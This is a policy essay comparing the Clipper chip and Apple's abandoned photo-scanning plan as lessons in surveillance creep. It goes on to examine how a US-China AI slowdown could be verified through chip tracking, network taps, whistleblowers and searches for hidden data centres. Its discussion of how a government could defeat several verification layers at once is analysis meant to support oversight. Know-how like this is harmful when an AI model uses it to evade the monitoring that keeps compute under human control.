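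An official question-and-answer sheet circulated by Godwin (1994) named the two key holders as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Both belonged to the executive branch, so they answered to the same president.

### Why Clipper failed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected from the start that the administration had decided before any public discussion and would use its influence to get all phone makers to adopt a National Security Agency standard (EFF, 1993). The government planned to buy several thousand of the devices. It would not say whether it might restrict stronger encryption if the voluntary scheme failed, and called this a "fundamental policy question" for a later review.

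The administration went ahead with the chip in February 1994, and the White House (1994) again presented it as a way to secure communications without obstructing lawful wiretaps. Later that year the cryptographer Matt Blaze reported that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption, because one of the chip's checks was too weak to prevent it.

The commercial objections were at least as serious. The US government could put pressure on American manufacturers but not on foreign ones, which could sell phones without escrowed keys both abroad and in the United States. The encryption method was also classified, so customers could not have it independently tested, and anyone could get strong encryption software such as PGP. The Department of Justice was the only significant buyer of Clipper phones. By 1996 the scheme had failed, before anyone could learn whether the two agencies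 would have guarded the keys properly.

### Matching photos against a hidden list

Apple's plan covered photos that users were uploading to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. It looked only for copies of images that child-safety organisations had already identified. An ordinary hash would miss a copy that somebody had resized, because any change to a file changes its hash. Apple therefore used a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which usually stays the same when someone crops, shrinks or recolours a picture. Apple (2021) set out the process in a review of the system's security:

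1. Child-safety organisations send Apple lists of hashes. Apple keeps only those that organisations in at least two countries have submitted, encrypts them, and includes them in the phone's operating system.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone compares its hash with the encrypted list. The cryptography hides the result even from the phone.
3. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted voucher, which contains the result and a low-resolution copy.
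4. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only if the account passes a threshold, initially about 30 matches.
5. A second hash checks the low-resolution copies, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show child abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation that works with the police.

The threshold relied on a method of dividing a secret into shares. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into 1,000 shares, any ten of which are enough to rebuild it, while nine reveal nothing. Phones would also send some fake vouchers, so that Apple could not count an account's matches until they passed the threshold.

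When Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos, it found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. On that assumption:

*average number of false matches = number of photos ÷ 1,000,000*

An account with 5 million photos would average five false matches. If the errors were independent, the chance of it reaching 30 would be about one in 35 trillion. Apple claimed the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. At that rate, a billion accounts would produce about one mistake every thousand years, even before human review.

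This figure covered accidental false matches but not deliberate ones. Within 48 hours of the NeuralHash code becoming public, people had made pictures that falsely matched unrelated ones. Apple's second hash and its reviewers would probably have kept such pictures from getting an innocent person reported, but enough of them could have overwhelmed the reviewers.

### The case against scanning on the device

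*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) makes the most detailed case against scanning of this kind. Its 14 authors, who include Blaze, specialise in cryptography and computer security. Their main objection is that scanning every device searches everyone without a warrant or grounds for suspicion, whereas Clipper at least required investigators to choose a suspect. The cost of a search also protects the public. The average US wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so police could not afford to tap everyone, but searching for one more picture costs almost nothing once every phone has a scanner.

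Abelson and colleagues describe several ways to widen Apple's system. Somebody could add other pictures to the list, such as photos of religious leaders who oppose a government, or Apple could lower the threshold. A software update could extend the search to text, or to files that the owner never uploads. Users would struggle to detect changes to the list because the law forbids them from possessing the original images. The European Union's proposals for scanning already covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse.

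Apple had promised to refuse any request to add other material to the list. It also pointed out that secretly altering the list would not by itself get innocent people reported, because its reviewers would notice that the pictures did not show child abuse. This is a good defence against a secret change, but a government could also order Apple to change the reviewers' instructions. Abelson and colleagues doubt that a company can resist such orders in countries where it has staff and large sales. They note that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

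They also cite Green Dam, software that China ordered for all PCs sold from 2009. It was meant to be a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Its bugs let any website a user visited take control of the computer. Green Dam's scanning went beyond its advertised purpose, but the example does not show that officials widened it after installation.

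### Why Apple dropped the plan

More than 90 civil-society organisations urged Apple to abandon its plans, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*. Apple delayed the launch, then made a final decision in December 2022 not to go ahead with the scanning, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). At the time, the company said only that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data", the technology site Cult of Mac reported.

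Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for it to revive the plan. Apple (2023) said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings. It warned that a search for one type of content could lead to searches for others, such as political activity, and that other governments might demand their own versions. It also cited cases on other platforms in which innocent people had got into trouble for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

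In 2021 Apple pointed to its two-country rule, its human reviewers and a way for outsiders to audit the list as assurance that nobody had reconfigured its scanning tool. By 2023 Apple was itself asking how users could be sure of this, so it evidently no longer thought those safeguards were enough.

Sarah Gardner, who runs the Heat Initiative, objected to Apple's decision to drop its scanning plan. She argued that detecting abuse images also protects the privacy of the people whose abuse they show. Apple instead expanded a feature that warns children about nude pictures on their own devices and gives Apple no access to the content. The feature avoids most of the danger of a wider search, but it does not find abuse images in adults' accounts.

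### How a narrow system can become a broad one

| | Clipper chip | Apple's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What does it check? | Nothing until investigators tap a phone | Every photo on its way to iCloud Photos |
| What does it disclose, and to whom? | A suspect's calls, to investigators with both parts of the key | Low-resolution copies of matching photos, to Apple once an account passes the threshold |
| Who can change its rules? | The US government | Apple, and the organisations that supply the list |
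| What does it miss? | Calls encrypted in another way | New images, and photos kept off iCloud |

Both systems could have disclosed far more than their designers intended, without any change to the phone's hardware. Officials could have released Clipper keys under looser rules, and Apple could have sent out a new list or new software.

Abelson and colleagues describe similar cases elsewhere. French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, an encrypted chat app used by drug dealers, by sending out an altered version through its trusted update server. The US government interpreted the Patriot Act as allowing it to collect Americans' call records in bulk. But neither Clipper nor Apple's scanner operated widely enough to show whether its scope would have grown, so they are better evidence of why people distrust such systems than of how often officials abuse them.

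### Testing the remedies

Publishing the rules is the simplest protection. Apple planned to publish a hash of every version of its list, which users could compare with the hash on their phones. Users would have noticed a change to the list, but they could not have used the hash to find out which pictures were on it. Rules for AI can often be more open, because nobody needs to hide a list of approved models or a limit on training. A government could still widen a public rule, but it would have to do so openly.

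Requiring several signers helps only if they are likely to disagree. The two agencies that held Clipper keys had the same boss. Apple's two-country rule was stronger, but Abelson and colleagues ask what would have happened if Russia and Belarus had submitted the same list. Because any two countries were enough, admitting more of them would have made the rule weaker. If *n* countries each have one organisation:

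*number of pairs that can add a picture = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2*

A requirement for both American and Chinese signatures on any rule for AI chips would be much harder to abuse than a requirement for signatures from any two of ten governments, because ten governments form 45 possible pairs. As with flexHEG updates, it would not protect people from a rule that both governments wanted. The signers must also control the software. Apple's rule covered only the list, and Apple alone wrote the code that applied the list.

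Open designs help outsiders find mistakes. Apple published enough about its system for researchers to expose weaknesses before the launch, and Abelson and colleagues praise it for this. Clipper's design was secret, so customers had to take the government's word for the strength of its encryption. Openness would also make a hidden change in purpose easier to notice, but it does not prevent the design's owner from making one.

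Fixed-function hardware, which can do only the job built into its circuits, gives stronger protection because nobody can change it with an update. A network tap that can only compute hashes cannot search for political opinions, and neither can a meter that can take only two power readings a second for a whole building. But Clipper was also a purpose-built chip, and its fixed circuits did not protect the keys stored elsewhere. The network tap has a similar weakness in the archive of prompts that the data centre has to keep. A flaw in fixed hardware also remains until somebody replaces the hardware.

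A duty to treat all users alike would stop the controller from singling anyone out. Apple intended to send the same software and list to every phone, so it could not have searched one journalist's phone for something different. Buterin's weekly signatures for AI chips would work the same way. However, treating everyone alike in a search means searching everyone, which Abelson and colleagues oppose most. They consider scanning a suspect's device under a court order more consistent with human-rights law. Equal treatment therefore suits limits on computing much better than searches of what people write.

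### Does private monitoring lead to general monitoring?

The argument came up again in replies to Gloria Z's article on screening AI requests inside sealed hardware. She considers the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst ways such a project could fail, but one commenter still urged her to drop the idea, arguing that somebody could write a similar article about private ways to keep children off the internet. In practice, the commenter said, agencies that want to watch everyone would outnumber people who care about privacy, and private monitoring would make general monitoring much easier to introduce.

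Another reply gives some support to this fear. Its author favours strict limits on AI and thought it would have been convenient if a central authority already decided what software could run on every server.

The danger depends on how much somebody would have to change to misuse a mechanism. Sealed screening software already reads every prompt, so an update could make it look for something else. The commenter's objection is strong against such software, and the remedies above would only partly meet it. The objection is much weaker against a chip licence or a location check. Neither receives any prompts, so a government that wanted to read conversations would have to build almost the whole system separately.

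Whether private screening adds a search also depends on what it replaces. Many AI companies already store users' prompts, and their staff can read some of them. Moving the screening into sealed hardware would reduce that access, whereas Apple's plan would have added a search to people's phones. But a government that forced private screening on services that currently scan nothing would also be adding a search.

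### Data centres are not phones

Limiting what AI chips may do is much less intrusive than scanning people's phones, because most of the proposed controls would apply to a few large data centres, not to millions of personal devices. People keep their photos, messages and private notes on their phones, and many install updates without examining them. A data centre's owner has engineers who can study an update and lawyers who can challenge it. Inspectors can visit large data centres to check that the hardware does only what it should, which they could never do for more than a billion Apple devices.

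The comparison is closer for software that reads prompts. Abelson and colleagues treat a system as private if it is intended to be a private space, even when somebody else owns the hardware. Many people use chatbots as private spaces. Having only a few data centres makes the danger worse, because one update could extend a search to millions of people at once.

Customers might also find a bad AI control harder to avoid than Clipper. Clipper failed partly because people could buy other phones or use free software, but a company that needs the most advanced AI chips has far fewer suppliers. Foreign buyers would still have a reason to look for alternatives, as China's complaints about alleged backdoors in Nvidia's chips suggest.

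The analogy with phone scanning is almost exact for small models that people download, since any check on their use would have to run on personal devices. Checking what people ask these models would be a much broader search than the one Apple abandoned, because the software would have to interpret new text instead of comparing photos with known images.

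## Verifying a slowdown between the United States and China

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of new AI models and to deploy only models that both governments have approved. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, because a country that slowed down alone could fall behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit the scale of training, track AI chips and ban some research. Compliance would be unusually hard to check, since either government could use its laws and intelligence services to hide a violation, and neither would let inspectors copy its best models.

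*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to establish that the other side's declared work was as described and followed the rules, that its known data centres did no other work, and that it has no hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the chips and ask how to bring new ones under control, how to find existing ones, and how to stop monitored ones from being used to break the rules. Most of the proposals they reviewed focus on monitored chips, but they expect hidden chips to be the first problem that defeats an agreement.

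### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. China would also have to admit inspectors to its factories. The draft treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

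Existing chips are scattered around the world. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

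Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch had located the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Both countries would have to declare the locations of most of the rest when they joined the agreement. Each government could then use the resulting register to see who owned the other country's chips and where they were, but not what people typed.

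The two countries would also have to decide whether to include gaming processors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, notes that the most powerful of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Excluding them would make the agreement much easier to carry out, but it would not cover some AI work.

### Declaring the work and checking it

Suppose a Chinese company declares that it used 50,000 chips throughout March to serve one approved model. Under the approach in the Oxford report, either the chips' security features or network taps would produce commitments to the model, the code and the results. The American verifier could then check a random sample, much as in the traffic audits. The checks would take place in a neutral data centre that both countries built and guarded together, rather than in a room in the company's building. Power sensors and compute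 accounting would help show whether the declared work accounted for all the chips' time.

The Oxford report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing needed, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that the treaty must also cover. It finds that either the chips' security features or the network devices might still work. The two countries could use both, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole system.

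These checks can establish which model ran, but somebody still has to decide which models to approve. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company can't deploy a model widely until it has been tested for whether it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. They point out that verifying a test score doesn't show that the test measures the danger.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. The system would not cover smaller users. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance on its own.

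| Layer | How it would work | New technology needed? | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run for confidential analysis | Yes | Some features are common, but the manufacturer may be untrustworthy and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices, including flexHEGs, intercept data passing between chips | Yes | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
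| Physical sensors | Power readings and reruns test whether declared work adds up | Yes | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | No | Ready to set up, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No | Has precedents, but skilled liars may escape |
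| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | No | Already in use, but outsiders struggle to check the evidence |

Several weak layers can together give strong assurance if they fail independently. If each had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance of escaping all six would be:

*0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent*

But a cheater may be able to defeat several at once. Devices attached to declared chips cannot monitor a secret site, so the verifier might have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. The chance of escaping those three would be:

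*0.5³ = 12.5 per cent*

A government that threatened its employees' families could weaken the whistleblower programme and the interviews together, which would raise the chance further.

### What could start now

Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every practical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials of a complete system.

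The Oxford report suggests that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years, like the integrated version of the flexHEG. The estimate of several months looks optimistic, since in mid-2026 researchers had only simulated the gateway for a network tap, at a tiny fraction of the speed a data centre needs.

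The report gives these estimates for different kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
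| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Others think human inspectors could already do enough of the verification. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres to question employees and examine equipment. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. The argument is reasonable for known sites, but it doesn't cover sites that inspectors have not found. The inspectors would also have access to valuable commercial secrets, which the technical layers are meant to protect. The Oxford report considers personnel checks quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves.

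### Weapons and mobile devices

The main exception to the Oxford report's optimism is in the last row of its table, which covers mobile AI devices such as weapons. The report finds that technical limits and political sensitivities make it extremely hard to design acceptable checks on the detailed behaviour of these devices. Inspectors can guard the doors and cables of a data centre because it stays in one place, but a drone moves around and may work without a network connection. An enemy that learned how the drone's software chose targets could also exploit that knowledge in a war.

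The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise may be valuable, but neither country has an obvious way to check what happens inside the other's command centres.

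Military data centres are somewhat easier to verify than weapons. The Oxford report recommends keeping AI chips away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the chips without learning about the equipment. It also suggests research into data centres in containers, which inspectors would examine and seal with monitoring equipment before the army moved them to an undisclosed location.

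### Looking for undeclared sites

The difficulty of finding a hidden data centre depends on its size. The table compares the signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe with the time each site would need to break a limit on training. The times assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent efficiency:

*time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)*

| H100 chips, or equivalent | Visible signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
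|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 790 years |

The treaty proposals that specify a strict limit set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A secret project would need about 80,000 chips to break a limit of 10²⁷ within a year, but a single container of chips would be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits more capable models. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to produce a dangerous model, so they may force negotiators to lower the limit.

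Satellites can help find large data centres without the other country's permission. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that an owner might hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips by disguising a site. Aircraft can take closer pictures, but a government can refuse them entry to its airspace.

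Inspectors could not easily visit every possible site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hidden site might also look like another kind of building.

Running a forbidden model takes even fewer chips than training one, so neither country could be confident that the other's government was not secretly running one. The agreement could still limit which models companies offer openly to millions of customers.

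For small sites, the best evidence would probably come from people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for them and their families. A US programme for reporting financial crime offers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The chance that somebody reports a secret project rises with the number of people who know about it. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87 per cent for a project with 200 staff and 18 per cent for one with 20. These figures assume that people decide independently. A government would also choose its most loyal staff for a secret project, which would make reports less likely.

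When a whistleblower identifies a building, inspectors need to get inside before anyone can empty it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever requested one, so the convention is better evidence that states will agree to such a rule than that they will use it.

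### Responding to a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should happen after somebody discovers a violation, although an agreement cannot deter cheating without a credible response. Baker and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that the agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as rules against the spread of nuclear weapons do. This would stop a country from blocking inspectors indefinitely while insisting that nobody had proved a violation.

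Under the draft treaty, operators of monitored data centres would switch off any hardware whose work nobody could verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. As a last resort, an operator could cut power to the whole building. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with devices that can both detect and punish violations, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

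Inspectors cannot force a government to keep its chips switched off. If one country expelled them and restarted a data centre with 100,000 chips, a training run there could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours but would need over nine months to reach 10²⁷. The other country would therefore have time to respond to a very large training run but almost none to respond to a small one. A country that already had an unapproved model could start running it immediately.

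The most believable penalty for breaking the agreement is that the other country would stop complying too. As with the traffic audits, this may not deter a government that expects to gain a decisive advantage. The Oxford report notes that the location of the most important hardware affects how each side views the risk that the other will leave. Chips in a neutral country would be harder for either government to seize, though both would probably resist sending them there.

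### Why research is harder to verify

A limit on computing may not stay effective for long if researchers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer chips. The draft treaty therefore also bans some research. Scher, who helped write the treaty, examines how governments could verify such a ban but does not try to settle exactly which research it should cover.

Much of this research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would monitor groups of more than 16 such chips, so a lot of research could take place below its lowest limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. A research result may also be an idea short enough to remember or send in a message,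 which makes it harder to contain than hardware.

Verifiers would have some advantages against secret research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need large clusters to find out which are useful. Inspectors could review the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would make it hard to use the results of secret research at scale. Few people can advance the field, probably tens of thousands. Scher expects that a criminal ban would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

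Verification is easier when there are few experts to monitor, but AI systems could remove that advantage. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any human specialists, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Anyone with access to the model could also copy the model.

### Where surveillance returns

Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking a ban on research, in four groups:

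| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, monitoring software on employees' computers, review before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, screening of users' prompts, a list of approved models |
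| The spread of dangerous knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI systems that can do AI research |

Five of the 28 ideas are not verification in the usual sense. For example, leaders could publicly tell their staff to report secret projects. Scher also warns that some may prove undesirable on closer inspection.

Many of these mechanisms monitor people much more closely than chip controls do. Researchers at high-risk organisations might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that report their activity to inspectors. Governments have imposed similar conditions on people who handle military secrets, but the treaty would impose them on civilian scientists whose work was previously legal. Lie detectors would be especially hard to justify, because they have not been shown to work as screening tools.

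Screening prompts would affect far more people. To catch anyone using AI for forbidden research, software would have to examine every prompt and response on monitored chips. Scher suggests automating this and involving a human only when necessary, so that nobody would read most users' conversations. But the software would still search every user's conversations, and a government could add political topics to the list of what it looks for. Scher names political repression and excessive surveillance among the main risks.

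Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk, because they collect information only when somebody chooses to report a violation. Search warrants can also be fairly narrow if an independent judge requires evidence about a particular place. Scher suggests an international judge approved by the host country, which would guard against both foreign overreach and a local cover-up. A slowdown that limited only large-scale computing could use these methods together with chip controls, and would not need to screen everyone's prompts. A broad ban on research would be much harder to enforce without such screening.

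### The politics in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic have also said they would support managing the pace of AI development, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

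Fist and colleagues propose limits that would apply only if automated research crossed an agreed threshold of danger. Companies would then move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or to serving users. Verifying this would require more than counting chips, since the same data centre could do any of these jobs. The report recommends several steps to prepare:

- A consortium of government and industry, led jointly by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would develop verification technology and pay for prototypes.
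- Researchers would get AI hardware on which to build the devices and try to break them.
- Prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems.
- The consortium would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
- American officials would use their talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Fist and colleagues write that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working in the field in August 2026. No organisation was responsible for having the technology ready in time. Public bodies have supported some of the groundwork. Britain's research funder commissioned the 2025 flexHEG series, and the UK AI Security Institute took part in a demonstration of mutually inspected code, but neither project tested an agreement between rival states.

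*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The quoted passages do not mention limits on AI or inspections. Before the November meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

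Sharing test methods could help the two countries agree on which models to approve, but a verified slowdown remains far off. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), while Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

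### Should they build it now?

The main argument for starting early is that political opinion can change faster than engineers can build and test hardware. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which governments cooperated deeply and fairly quickly. If an AI disaster produced the same urgency, governments without tested devices would have only crude options. Fist and colleagues mention large-scale inspections and data-centre shutdowns, and warn that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for a complete pause. The Oxford report also gives an encouraging Cold War precedent, in which new ways to verify missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons possible.

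Preparing to verify a slowdown would cost little compared with the data centres that might be monitored. Fist and colleagues estimate that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars. But nobody has estimated the cost of a complete system for two countries, including its neutral data centre, inspectors and permanent guards. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their report, Fist and colleagues say they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages. They fear that governments would regulate badly or give too much power to a few companies.

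Either country might also refuse to let the other's inspectors in. The AI Frontiers essay argues that China would have strong reasons to agree if the United States slowed down first and offered to open its own data centres in return. This is a guess, and the Chinese government has already alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American rules and later expanding them into an international agreement, which would at least let engineers test the equipment without waiting for China.

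China could be less willing to trust the results if the United States leads the research. Fist and colleagues acknowledge this and would ideally involve other governments, or at least let them observe, but they prioritise speed. In the same report, they recommend more spying on Chinese AI companies and tighter controls on chips. Spying and verification can coexist, as they did in nuclear arms control, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American inspection device was also meant for spying. Joint tests on a small cluster that contained no secrets would address this suspicion better than finished American equipment, and neither country would have to slow its AI development to take part.
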